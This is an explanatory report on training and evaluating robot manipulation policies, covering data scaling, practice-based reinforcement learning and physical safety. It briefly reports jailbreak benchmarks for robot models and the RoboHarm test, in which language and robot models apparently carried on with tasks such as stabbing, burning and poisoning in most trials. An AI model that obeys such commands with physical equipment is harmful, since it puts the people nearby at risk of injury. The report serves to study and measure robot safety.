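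*The Curse of Precision* (2026) describes physical precision and performance with new places and objects as largely separate goals for data collection. A policy that recognises mugs in any kitchen may still close its gripper a centimetre to one side. Training data from more kitchens would not necessarily correct that error. Recording more grasps on one table may also leave the robot unprepared for another kitchen.

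The broadly pretrained VLAs did worse than the narrow, single-task policies, so broader pretraining does not explain the better results. Lin and colleagues also started with a pretrained image encoder, but they retrained all of it on their demonstrations. When they froze the encoder, the bottle score dropped from 0.90 to 0.00. Emukpere and colleagues froze π0.5's image encoder, which may have limited how precisely the model could locate objects.

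The amount of training also differed. Lin and colleagues trained their policy with the most data for 75 passes through that data. Emukpere and colleagues trained by default for 30,000 steps of 128 examples, or 3.84 million examples in all. Their 100,000 demonstrations contain about 5 million moments, so training ended before one full pass. Longer training might have helped, so their result is weak evidence that more data of this kind is useless.

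### Pretrained and single-task policies compared

In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute tested whether broad pretraining helps when conditions change. They pretrained a policy on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, fine-tuned it on one task at a time, and compared it with policies trained from scratch on the same task data. They ran 1,800 physical trials, in which the evaluators did not know which policy was running, and over 47,000 simulated ones.

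On 16 simulated tasks that the pretraining data included, the fine-tuned policy was significantly better than a policy without pretraining on three tasks under normal conditions, and on ten after the researchers changed the lighting, textures and cameras. Success rates still fell on most tasks, but the fine-tuned policy's overall lead grew, so pretraining reduced the gap between normal and changed conditions without closing it.

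The physical results are less clear. The fine-tuned policy was significantly better on two of three tasks under normal conditions and in two of five comparisons that used new objects or a different robot station. Each policy had 50 trials per task and condition. Barreiros and colleagues note that a success rate based on 50 trials typically has a 95% interval 20 to 30 percentage points wide, and they warn that many robotics papers may be measuring noise.

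Pretraining also reduced the task data needed, by a factor of three to five according to the team. One physical task was setting a breakfast tray, which included pouring cereal and fetching toast. The pretrained policy made more progress on it after fine-tuning on 15% of the 229 demonstrations than the single-task policy did after training on all of them. Without fine-tuning, the pretrained policy had no consistent advantage, even on tasks in its training data. Barreiros and colleagues think its small language component was partly responsible.

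Some results depended on details of the data other than its amount. In one simulated task, turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned policy never moved in 89 of 200 trials. The team traced such delays to pauses at the start of demonstrations. When they removed the pauses from the pretraining data, the pretrained policy started promptly but did the wrong task more often. They also discovered, too late to repeat the physical trials, that they had scaled some recordings incorrectly. In a simulated check, fixing the error made little difference under normal conditions, but under changed conditions it significantly improved the pretrained policy on 4 of 16 tasks.

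### Thousands of hours of robot data and human video

Studies in 2026 used much more data. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, pretrained a VLA on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 or 20,000 hours of video filmed from people's own viewpoint. They measured how well each version predicted hand movements in videos it had not trained on. The prediction error, L, closely followed

L = a − b × log D,

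where D is the number of hours and a and b are constants. Each doubling of the data therefore lowers the error by the same amount, whereas under a power law it removes the same fraction. The fit was nearly perfect over the five points (R² = 0.998).

For models fine-tuned on robot demonstrations, the average progress score on five tasks, including sorting cards and using a syringe, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of human video to 0.71 with 20,000, or about 0.095 per doubling. At that pace, the score would reach its maximum of 1 at around 170,000 hours, so the trend has to flatten at some point. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, calls it an open question how far the trend in prediction error extends. The tests used the same kind of laboratory set-up as the robot demonstrations. They show that human video helps a robot learn a difficult task, but don't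 measure how much performance drops in a new home.

*UniWAM* (2026) comes closer to measuring that. Its policy, which also learns to predict how a scene will change, was pretrained on 250 to 5,000 hours of robot data, with or without an equal amount of human video. Prediction error again fell linearly with the logarithm of hours, and success on physical tasks outside the training conditions improved as it fell. Human video seemed to help only when there was a lot of data, perhaps because a model trained on little data cannot overcome the differences between human hands and grippers. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) used robot data alone and found that success on 25 tasks and three kinds of robot kept rising from 3,000 to 20,000 hours.

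Studies of larger data sets have mostly measured how prediction error changes as data is added. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), using over 100,000 hours of real-world recordings, reports that errors in predicted actions fell with more data. Results from models with 2, 5 and 10 billion parameters trained on 20,000 hours suggested that the bottleneck was data rather than model size. Generalist found a power law across data sets of up to 270,000 hours, but *Physical AI* notes that Generalist's models with about a billion parameters stopped improving, while those with seven billion or more continued to improve. Models may need to be larger to benefit from more data.

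Prediction error is an unreliable substitute for physical trials. In one comparison by Lin and colleagues, the policy with the lower error (0.0049 against 0.0060) scored lower on the robot (0.72 against 0.90).

Hours of data are also a crude measure of variety. *Ego4WAM* (2026) found that more hours of human video did not always improve performance, and that the range of tasks had a separate effect. Human video reduced the need for robot data but could not fully replace it. A narrow task may need very little human video or robot data. In *HumanEgo* (2026), a robot learned to serve bread with 95% success from 30 minutes of human video, compared with 65% from 30 minutes of teleoperation. The human recordings had less idle time and covered more positions and paths.

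The variety of robot bodies in the training data can also matter. According to *Physical AI*, adding computer-generated bodies improved performance on unfamiliar robots much more than adding data for bodies already in the training set. The best policy controlled two real Unitree robots without further training.

### Predicting failure in 1,000 homes

A developer with such a curve will want to extend it. Suppose a robot fails in 40% of trials in new homes after training in 10 homes, and in 20% after training in 100. These figures are invented. If failure follows the power law F = β × N^(−α), then

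α = log₁₀(40/20) ≈ 0.30.

The failure rate halves with every tenfold increase in the number of homes, so the 20% measured at 100 homes leads to a prediction of 10% at 1,000. But even 680 independent trials would leave a margin of error of about three percentage points on the 20% figure. The table shows what happens if the true rate is at either end of that margin.

| Failure after 100 homes | α | Predicted failure after 1,000 | Homes needed for 1% failure |
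|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 0.37 | 7% | 200,000 |
| 20% | 0.30 | 10% | 2.1 million |
| 23% | 0.24 | 13% | 46 million |

The prediction for 1,000 homes is good enough for planning. Estimates of the number of homes needed for a 1% failure rate vary by a factor of more than 200, so they are nearly useless.

The failure rate may also have a floor. If 5% of trials fail because the gripper cannot open certain drawers, no amount of data will remove those failures. Applying the power law only to the other failures gives a total failure rate of about 11% at 1,000 homes, which is hard to distinguish from 10%, but the rate would never fall to 1%. Lin and colleagues say that such a floor may exist but that six points per curve were too few to estimate it.

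They predicted from a fitted line that the mouse task would need 1,191 pairs of places and objects to reach a score of 0.99. The last measured scores improved faster than that line, and a line through only the last three points gives about 175 pairs. *RoboJEPA* (2026) tested this kind of extrapolation for world models, using computing power instead of the number of homes. It fitted curves to the errors of models with up to 2 billion parameters and used them to predict the errors of models with 4 and 8 billion. Predictions from a plain power law were off by two to three times as much as those from a curve whose steepness could change.

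All these curves describe training before deployment. *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that they do not directly describe a robot that keeps learning from its own work.

### Rare events

Common problems, such as missed grasps, dominate average failure rates. Suppose that 20% of trials fail and that one trial in 10,000 ends with the robot starting a fire. If more data halves the ordinary failures but doesn't reduce the fires, the failure rate falls to just over 10%, and the curve of failure rate against data looks the same as it would if the fires had halved too. A test with 40 trials, or even 4,000, would probably include no fires.

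Collecting data in more homes adds rare hazards to the training data only slowly, just as driving more miles adds rare road situations only slowly. If a home has a loose cooker knob that the robot's arm can turn, the policy learns little about avoiding it unless someone records how to work around it. A developer could fit loose knobs in a mock kitchen, collect demonstrations there and count the robot's mistakes with the knobs separately from its other failures.

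## Learning from robots' own experience after deployment

Skilled operators rarely make the mistakes a robot makes, so their demonstrations seldom show how to recover from them, even when collected in more homes. Ross and colleagues saw this problem in the video game Super Mario Bros. Their expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. A policy that imitated it often got stuck against obstacles, and more demonstrations did not help because none showed how to get unstuck.

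Robots can improve more from practice with human corrections than from additional demonstrations. *SOP* (2026), from the robot maker AgiBot, started with a policy that succeeded in about 57% of trials at restocking shop shelves. Adding 80 hours of demonstrations raised its success rate to 61.2%. Three hours of practice, during which people corrected the robots' mistakes, raised it to 80.0%. That practice totalled at most 12 robot-hours across the four robots in the experiment.

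### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects the missing examples from the policy's own mistakes. An expert first performs the task, and the developer trains a policy on the recordings. The policy then takes control while the expert supplies the right action for every situation it reaches. The developer adds these labelled situations to the earlier data, trains a new policy on all of it and repeats the process. After enough rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies

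J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε + a constant.

J is again the expected total cost and T the number of steps. ε is now the error rate in situations that the policies themselves reached, and u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With one error per thousand steps, a task of 100 steps and a u of 5, the term uTε is 0.5, while the corresponding term in the bound for plain imitation is 10. Doubling the task length raises these figures to 1 and 40. If the expert cannot recover from a mistake, such as dropping a glass, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

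Ross and colleagues also tested DAgger in a kart-racing game. A policy trained only to imitate a human expert kept falling off the track, no matter how many laps the expert demonstrated. The policy trained with DAgger stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each.

People struggle to specify the right movement for a robot arm at every moment, so *SOP* and other recent systems use a variant of DAgger called HG-DAgger, in which a person watches the robot and takes over only when it is about to fail. This takes less effort, but someone still has to watch. The policy also learns only by copying human movements, so it is unlikely to become much faster than the person.

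### Practice and scoring in π∗0.6

Reinforcement learning can also use the robot's own attempts, including failed ones. The difficulty is working out which movements to copy, because a mistake can cause a failure much later in the task. *π∗0.6* (2025), Physical Intelligence's announcement of a VLA trained this way, gives the example of a robot that can't insert an espresso machine's filter holder because it picked the holder up at a bad angle.

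The method, which Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, call RECAP, starts with a policy fine-tuned on demonstrations of one task. The robot attempts the task many times, and a person labels each attempt a success or a failure. In some attempts an operator also takes over to correct mistakes. Each time step t then gets a reward:

- r_t = −1 at every step before the end
- r_t = 0 at the end of a successful attempt
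- r_t = −C_fail, a large penalty, at the end of a failed one.

A second network, the value function V, learns to predict the total reward still to come from the camera images and the instruction. For an attempt that is going to succeed, this is minus the number of steps left. The team then calculates the advantage of each action, which measures whether the next 50 steps (one second) went better than the value function expected:

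A_t = r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_(t+49) + V(o_(t+50)) − V(o_t).

Suppose the value function predicts 1,000 remaining steps before a grasp. If it predicts 930 a second (50 steps) later, the robot has saved 20 steps, and A = −50 − 930 + 1,000 = 20. After a bad grasp it might predict 1,200 instead, which makes A = −250. The value function can mark the grasp as a mistake long before the insertion fails, if it was trained on enough similar attempts.

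Finally, the team turns each advantage into a label I_t, which is "positive" if A_t exceeds a threshold for the task and "negative" otherwise. They usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's own data counts as positive. Human corrections always do. Training minimises

E_D [ −log π_θ(a | o, ℓ) − α log π_θ(a | I, o, ℓ) ],

where ℓ is the instruction and α sets the weight of the second term. The first term is ordinary imitation, and the second is imitation with the label as an extra input. (In practice the team used one term and left out the label 30% of the time.) The policy thus learns from bad actions too, but as examples of what "negative" means. At run time the prompt always says "positive".

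### What practice changed

The team compared the final policies with ones fine-tuned only on demonstrations. Throughput is the number of successes per hour.

| Task | Practice data | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | Two rounds of 300 attempts, no corrections | Throughput up 50%; success above 90% after the first round |
| Fold varied laundry (tested on button-up shirts) | 450 attempts, plus 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled; failures about halved |
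| Make a double espresso | 414 attempts, plus 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled; failures about halved |
| Assemble and label a box in a factory | Two rounds of 600 attempts, plus 360 with corrections | Throughput fell after the first round, then about doubled |

The final success rate was above 90% on every task except varied laundry. The announcement describes a larger gain on espresso, with the success rate also more than doubling. The two accounts can't both be right, because if halving the failures left a success rate just above 90%, the starting rate was about 80% and could not have doubled.

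Physical Intelligence also ran the policies for long periods. One made espresso drinks for 13 hours, another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours, and a third assembled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory. These runs are good evidence of endurance, but the company did not report a count of failed attempts.

In another experiment, the team tried to remove a single fault in a policy, which often folded T-shirts with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the policy folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. The 2025 paper says the policy learned this without human corrections, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment. The result therefore shows that practice can remove a particular fault, but it is weaker evidence that a robot can do so without human corrections.

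### Training only a small part of the policy

RECAP retrains the whole VLA, which took an average of about 200 hours on an H100 chip per round. Training much smaller networks takes less computing. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced HIL-SERL, which learns from demonstrations, the robot's attempts and human takeovers. It mastered precise tasks within hours of robot time, but each policy learned only one task and had none of a VLA's broad pretraining.

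Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, combined the two approaches. They froze a VLA, π0.6, and trained an extra network to compress its internal encoding of the scene into one short list of numbers, the RL token. A decoder has to rebuild the full encoding from the token, which forces the token to keep the useful information. Two small networks then learn from practice. The critic, Q, estimates the future reward of an action, and the actor adjusts the movements that the VLA proposes. The actor's training minimises

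E [ −Q(x, a) + β‖a − ã‖² ].

Here x is the token together with the robot's joint or hand position, ã is the VLA's proposed chunk of movements, and a is the actor's version of that chunk. The larger β is, the closer the robot stays to the VLA's proposal and the less freedom it has to experiment.

Xu and colleagues used this on the hardest few seconds of four tasks: driving a screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in a charger and an Ethernet cable. The robot practiced each task for between 15 minutes and 5 hours, not counting resets and other overhead. Its success rate at driving the screw rose from 20% to 65%. On the two plugging tasks, where the VLA was already fairly reliable, the robot became about three times as fast in those few seconds. Half of its Ethernet insertions were faster than every human demonstration, partly because it had learned a movement that none of the demonstrations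 contained, pressing and wiggling the connector when it caught on the housing.

HIL-SERL failed to learn the Ethernet task with the same amount of data. It chooses one command at a time, so an insertion of 5 to 20 seconds takes 250 to 1,000 decisions before any reward. The actor in *RL Token* chooses ten commands at once, which cuts this to between 25 and 100 decisions. DAgger matched RL Token's success rate but was slower. RL Token's developers ran this comparison on only one task, so it doesn't show that HIL-SERL is generally worse.

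### Pooling experience from many robots

Because a single robot practises slowly, *SOP* connected ten of AgiBot's two-armed robots to one shared policy. Four restocked groceries, three folded laundry and three assembled boxes. Each uploaded its attempts and any human corrections to a central computer, which kept training the policy and typically sent back an update within seconds or tens of seconds. After three hours of training with a method called HG-DAgger, success rates on the three kinds of task were between 94% and 98%. Another method, RECAP, did worse in the same system, especially on groceries, where *SOP* suggests that the variety of objects made it hard to learn an accurate value function.

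Using more robots sped up learning but increased total robot time. One robot took 174 minutes to reach 80% success on groceries, while four took 72 minutes, or 287 robot-minutes in total, about 65% more. After three hours, the policy trained with four robots succeeded 92.5% of the time, compared with 80.5% for the policy trained with one.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) used up to 96 robots and no further human corrections once the initial policy was ready, though people still reset the scene and marked each attempt as a success or failure. When a robot fails, the software takes up to three seconds of images and joint positions from just before the failure and searches the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments. Training then imitates those successful segments more often, which gives the policy more practice in situations where robots have failed. On a phone-packaging task,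 the success rate rose from 79.2% (95 of 120 trials) to 98.3% (118 of 120).

### How π0.7 uses failures and specialists

RECAP produces a separate specialist for each task, so a household that wanted laundry and coffee would need two policies. π0.7 is a single general policy that also learns from robots' own experience. Its labelled training data includes both failed attempts and the behaviour of policies that had already improved through reinforcement learning.

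The quality labels work much like RECAP's "positive" and "negative" labels. The policy learns to associate a dropped cup with prompts that describe a poor attempt, and a specialist's quick, clean fold with prompts that ask for speed and quality. Deleting recordings of failed attempts would also discard any useful parts, such as a good grasp before the drop.

General training of this kind could make a skill that a specialist learned at one workstation usable in other rooms and on other robots. π0.7 did better than earlier models in unfamiliar kitchens and bedrooms, but it differed from them in several ways, so the comparison cannot show how much the labelled failures contributed.

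### Did the robot practise where it was tested?

A policy may improve with practice because it learns skills that work anywhere, such as recovering from a missed grasp, or because it learns details of one place, such as the height of a table or the glare from a window. Developers can tell these apart only by testing the policy somewhere it has not practised. In the conference version of *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) say that they tested each policy in the setting where it had practised.

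| Work | Where the robots practised | What was new in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Amin and colleagues | The intended place of use for each task | Not the place |
| Xu and colleagues | Four precise tasks | Slightly different starting positions |
| *SOP* | Shelves, laundry and boxes | About 30% of the grocery items, all of them familiar from pretraining |
| *Learning from Fleet Experience* | Five tasks on up to 96 robots | Two robots that had supplied no training data |

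The main exception is the folding session in a new home, but Physical Intelligence gave no success rate for it and did not run the earlier policy in the same home, so it doesn't show how much practice elsewhere had helped. The tests on two extra robots do rule out the possibility that the policy had merely adapted to the quirks of particular machines, though switching to another copy of the same robot is a much smaller change than moving to another family's kitchen.

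Changes in appearance are a particular concern, because hours of practice under one lamp do little to teach a robot to ignore the lighting. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) notes that earlier work on reinforcement learning with human help, including HIL-SERL, did not explicitly consider visual robustness.

*Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) provides some evidence that gains can extend to new tasks. It trained one policy by reinforcement learning on many tasks together, and the policy also improved on tasks outside the training set. A developer could then run this training once instead of repeating it for every new task. The result doesn't show that a policy would also improve in new homes, though the same approach might work there.

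For homes, let S₀(h) be a policy's success rate in home h before practice and S₁(h) its rate afterwards. Practice in home 1 narrows that home's gap by

S₁(1) − S₀(1).

The general improvement is the average increase in success rate, S₁(h) − S₀(h), over homes where no robot practised. Figure could measure both this and the improvement in practice homes by letting its robots practise in 15 of its 30 rented homes, then testing the old and new policies in all 30. Suppose success rose from 56% to 85% in the practice homes but only to 60% in the others. The robots would have learned mostly about the 15 practice homes. If success in the other homes rose to 80% instead, customers could benefit from practice elsewhere.

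A factory may only need its robot to improve at its own site, because the robot will assemble thousands of boxes at the same table. Improving a robot for a single household would take much more time and effort relative to its use. A round of T-shirt practice took 300 attempts, so a family that washes 60 garments a week would need five weeks to supply one round, and someone would have to judge every fold. If improvements in one home also help robots in others, 100 such families could supply the same number of attempts in about eight hours.

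### The costs of practice

**Rewards.** A policy trained on rewards learns the behavior that the reward favors. RECAP subtracts one point per step, so the size of the failure penalty determines how much risk is worth taking to save time. Suppose a careful method takes 1,000 steps and fails 2% of the time, while a hasty one takes 600 steps and fails 10% of the time. With a failure penalty of 2,000, the careful method's expected total is −1,040 and the hasty method's is −800, so the hasty method scores higher. With a penalty of 10,000, the totals are −1,200 and −1,600, so the careful method scores higher. The two methods score the same at a penalty of 5,000.

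The success label matters just as much, because a robot has no reason to avoid scratching a table if the person judging its fold ignores the scratch. Amin and colleagues had their judges check several aspects of quality, including damage to the boxes. *SOP* and *RL Token* suggest that other models could eventually do the judging, but a model that labeled failures as successes would train the robot to repeat them.

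After each attempt, someone has to reset the scene, for example by crumpling the shirt again or unplugging the cable. *SOP* excludes this human time from its throughput figures. Real work can reduce the need for resets, because a laundry basket or a stack of flat boxes already holds the next item. But someone still has to clean up spilled coffee, and a failure often leaves the scene in a state that the robot can't yet handle.

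Practice also wears out equipment. In the 96-robot run, a fault occurred every 22 minutes on average across the fleet, or about once every 35 hours per robot. The other robots kept working, and faults took up only 1.3% of total robot time. A household with only one robot would have no working robot during a fault.

Training a policy on one job can make it worse at others, a problem called forgetting. Heo and colleagues saw this when they fine-tuned π0.5 on new viewpoints for a single task. Amin and colleagues restart each round of training from the pretrained model, which they found helps avoid drift over several rounds. *SOP* gives every task equal weight and draws at least 20% of each task's training data from older data. It did well on all its tasks at once, but leaves open how a fleet could keep adding new skills without losing old ones.

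**Household data.** Pooling experience usually means sending camera recordings out of the building. The robots in *SOP* upload every attempt to cloud storage, and those in *Learning from Fleet Experience* also rely on remote computers to choose their movements. Companies could avoid recording their customers by having robots practise in rented homes, but they would miss faults that appear only in customers' homes. Because the networks in *RL Token* are small, a robot might instead train them on a computer in the house, with the owner judging its attempts, and never upload the video. This would improve the robot's performance in that home, but the company would learn little that could help anyone else.

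A robot can discover a better movement only by trying something different, and some of those trials will go wrong. Xu and colleagues limit the danger by keeping the actor close to the VLA's proposals and allowing a person to take over. Removing the penalty for deviating from the proposals harmed performance more than any other change they tested. When the actor did not receive the proposals as input, it eventually performed as well but failed more often during training. RECAP relies on random variation in the policy and on human corrections to find new solutions, an approach Amin and colleagues call relatively naive.

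Staying close to a sensible policy makes wild movements less likely, but the penalty measures only how far a command differs from the proposal, not how much harm the difference could cause. A five-millimetre difference is harmless when a robot is folding a towel, but it could tip over a pan of hot oil.

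## Physical harm and the safeguards against it

Most failed trials hurt nobody. Whether a failure injures someone depends on how much energy the robot has, what it is holding, who is nearby and whether it can stop safely.

### From a failed trial to an injury

Suppose the moving part of a light tabletop arm has a mass of 2 kg and travels at 0.5 m/s. Its kinetic energy, ½mv², is 0.25 joules, and a person it bumps will probably feel only a nudge. If a 60 kg humanoid falls over and its centre of mass drops by 0.7 metres, the fall releases about 410 joules, more than 1,600 times as much. Some of that energy would go into the floor, but the rest could badly injure a child.

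The two robots also respond differently when someone cuts the power. An arm with brakes that lock automatically stays where it is, so an emergency stop nearly always makes it safer. A humanoid on two legs needs its motors to keep its balance, so without power it falls and may land on the person who pressed the button.

Holding a pan of hot oil makes both robots more dangerous. The oil can burn people however slowly the arm moves, so the arm's low energy no longer protects them, and a sudden stop can cause a spill. A humanoid that loses power falls with the pan. The safest response for either robot is usually to put the pan on a stable surface and back away, but that requires power and a working policy, and the policy may be what failed.

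### How injuries can rise as robots improve

If robots attempt n chores with success rate S, and c is the chance that a failed attempt injures someone, then

expected injuries = n × (1 − S) × c.

The table uses invented figures, with c fixed at 1 in 100,000.

| | Early fleet | Later fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Chores per robot per day | 2 | 4 |
| Chores per year | 7.3 million | 73 million |
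| Success rate | 90% | 98% |
| Failures per year | 730,000 | 1.46 million |
| Expected injuries per year | 7.3 | 14.6 |

The failure rate falls fivefold, but use grows tenfold, so injuries double. Each household is still safer, because its robot fails fewer times a year. That could change if owners start letting the robot handle hot pans. If c also rose fivefold, each household would face twice its original risk.

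A fair comparison of robots and people needs a human injury rate for the same chores, as it does for driving. People burn themselves while frying too, so more robot injuries alone would not prove that robots are worse. The formula also leaves out injuries during chores that the robot completes.

### Damage that final-state scores miss

Most household benchmarks check only where objects are at the end of a task. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (Rasouli, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens during the task. It uses BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulated benchmark of household activities, and the two best policies from the benchmark's 2025 competition, RLC and Comet, which both build on π0.5.

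The benchmark's own measure, the Q-score, is the share of a task's N sub-goals that hold at the end. With g_i equal to 1 if sub-goal i holds and 0 otherwise,

Q = (1/N) Σ g_i.

Rasouli and colleagues proposed two stricter versions:

sQ = (1/N) Σ g_i p_i h_i

seQ = (Σ g_i p_i h_i + Σ s_j) / (N + M).

The placement term p_i is 0 if an object that should stand upright, such as a kettle, ends up tilted by more than 30°. The handling term h_i is 0 if the robot dropped or mishandled something fragile, electrical, full or cooked. The seQ score also covers M supporting objects, such as a chopping board. For each one, s_j is 0 if the robot knocks it down or shifts it by more than 10 cm, but touching it does not by itself lower the score.

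In one example, a robot has to put three appliances in a cabinet and close the door. It gets all three inside but drops the mixer on the way and leaves the door open. Its Q is 3/4 and its sQ is 2/4.

The table gives averages over 20 tasks.

| Measure | RLC | Comet |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 0.256 | 0.192 |
| sQ | 0.239 | 0.173 |
| seQ if the robot had disturbed no supporting object | 0.395 | 0.338 |
| seQ | 0.356 | 0.304 |
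| Violations per attempt involving target objects | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Violations per attempt involving supporting objects | 0.35 | 0.31 |

RLC's score falls only 7% from Q to sQ and Comet's only 10%, although both policies committed about 0.9 violations per attempt. Many of these violations did not lower the score because the robot never achieved the sub-goal, so it had no point to lose. When cooking bacon, for example, Comet averaged 4.8 violations per attempt, but its Q and sQ were both 0.057.

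The seQ score has the opposite problem, because a robot earns points for not disturbing the chopping board. On the meat-canning task, Comet scored 0 on Q but 0.182 on seQ. The violation counts are therefore more informative than either adjusted score.

These measures may also understate the danger from better policies. Rasouli and colleagues note that the robots often got stuck early, for example because they could not grasp an object, and a stuck robot has little chance to break anything. A policy that gets further into each task will handle more plates and bottles. The measures also track only objects, not people, so they cannot be used to estimate injuries.

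Other simulated tests found damage during successful attempts. *OopsieVerse* (2026) ran Nvidia's GR00T 30 times on each household task, and the model frequently caused damage even on tasks it usually completed. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) ranked 24 policies by success and by safety, and the two orders differed. Its rules allow movements a task requires, such as tilting a bottle to put it in a wine rack. A small pilot with a physical arm also found successful attempts that were unsafe.

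### What ASIMOV tests can show about movement

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks mostly test a model's knowledge of danger. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first version, which covered hazards that a robot has to recognize from the meaning of a scene. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced version 2.0, which draws on injury reports from American hospitals. It has 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 images, each image paired with a limit on the robot, such as a maximum load.

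The best models of September 2025 identified the likely injury in more than 90% of written scenarios. Accuracy was 27% lower on video for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% lower for GPT-5. When asked to point to objects that a particular robot could safely handle, models broke the stated limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model. Those models are now old, but the results show that tests on written scenarios can make a model look safer than it is when it works from images.

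One video test asked for the last moment at which a robot could have prevented an injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average, long enough for a hand moving at half a metre per second to travel nearly 40 centimetres. The test required only a timestamp, so even a perfect answer would not show that a robot could brake or reach the person in time.

The newer versions are closer to how robots operate. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026) announced ASIMOV-Agentic in July. The benchmark tests whether a reasoning model that gives orders to a VLA refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when unsure. ASIMOV-Jailbreak followed on 10 November and tests resistance to prompts meant to trick a robot's model into unsafe behaviour. Google reported 99.5% resistance for Gemini 4 Argon, according to EconoTimes'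 *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026).

A reasoning model can pass both tests while the VLA that carries out its orders still causes an accident. For example, the model may approve the reasonable order "move the kettle", and the arm may then clip the handle and knock the kettle over. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, makes the related point that ASIMOV-Agentic tests a model's behaviour but does not certify a whole robot or settle what the robot may do at a particular site.

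RoboHarm, a test by Robocurve, used real two-armed robots instead. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and the robot model MolmoAct2 explicitly refused in only 22 of 300 trials of five hazardous tasks. Twenty of those refusals came from one model on one task. If the trials were evenly divided, that model refused the task every time, and the other combinations of model and task produced two refusals in 280 trials. These results show that safe behaviour in conversation is weak evidence of what a model will do with a robot's arms, although the refusal count does not measure how often the arms completed the hazardous tasks.

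### Injuries, near misses and lawsuits

The public record for humanoid and home robots to late 2026 is thin and consists mostly of allegations. In the best-known case, Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025 (Ngo 2025, *Engineer says he was fired*). Gruendel alleges that Figure dismissed him for warning executives that its robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. Newsio (2025) reports that Figure dismissed him in September, days after what his lawyers call his most direct and documented safety complaints.

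According to The Rundown Robotics, Gruendel also says in the complaint that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door, and that executives pushed to weaken safety plans. Aigazine, a less reliable source, describes an allegation that early prototypes moved erratically within inches of employees and nearly hit one in the head.

Figure denies wrongdoing and says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, according to Notebookcheck's *Whistleblower lawsuit claims Figure AI robots have the strength to fracture skulls*. The dismissal and the lawsuit are facts, but Gruendel's accounts of the reason for his dismissal, the near misses and the robot's force are claims, and these reports contain no court finding on any of them. The alleged incidents are near misses and a damaged refrigerator, with no one injured. As safety chief, Gruendel would have been well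 placed to know about such things, but he is also suing for wrongful dismissal and has an interest in the outcome.

There are more injury claims about delivery robots, wheeled machines that share pavements with the public. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) describes a suit against Starship Technologies by a parking attendant, who alleges that one of its robots knocked her to the ground in autumn 2023. Cortright (2026), in *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company*, also mentions a New Jersey cyclist who planned to sue Uber and another company after a robot allegedly hit him. These are also allegations, and we can learn little from them about humanoids. But if the parking attendant's account is right, even a small robot can injure someone by making them fall.

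None of these reports includes the number of hours the robots worked, so an injury rate cannot be calculated from them. A short list of incidents could mean that humanoids are safe, that few work near people, or that companies settle matters privately.

### Limits on speed and force

The oldest safeguard is to make contact gentle or prevent it. Engineers can cap a robot's force, pad its joints, or slow it when a person approaches. If a hand moves at speed v, the robot takes t seconds to react and then brakes at a rate a, its stopping distance is

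d = vt + v²/(2a).

A robot's hand moving at 1 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², travels 30 centimetres in the 0.4 seconds it takes to stop. A person walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers another 60 centimetres in that time, so the robot has to detect the person at least 90 centimetres away to avoid contact. At a quarter of the speed, the required distance is still about 43 centimetres, because the person covers most of it. Slow robots therefore still need to detect people early, and a hot pan can burn someone even if the robot holding it stays within its speed and force limits.

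A separate safety controller enforces limits on the robot's movement, whatever the policy commands. It is usually a small conventional program that monitors positions and speeds, so engineers can check it far more thoroughly than a network with billions of parameters. But it can act only on what its sensors measure, so a controller that tracks only speed and distance cannot detect that a pan is hot.

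AI models can add a further layer of protection. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* cautions that the company's feature for detecting people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A robot therefore still needs protection that works when the model fails to notice someone.

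Safety layers can also prevent a robot from completing its task. *VLA-Stem* (2026) simulated a robot picking up a cube near a fixed obstacle. With an existing safety layer, VLSA-ARM, the robot collided in 22.5% of trials and succeeded in only 15.2%. With VLA-Stem's own layer, which treats the VLA's path as a guide and learns to adjust it, the robot collided about as often (23.2%) but succeeded in 52.2% of trials. Even with the better layer, a robot that collides in nearly a quarter of trials still needs other protection around people.

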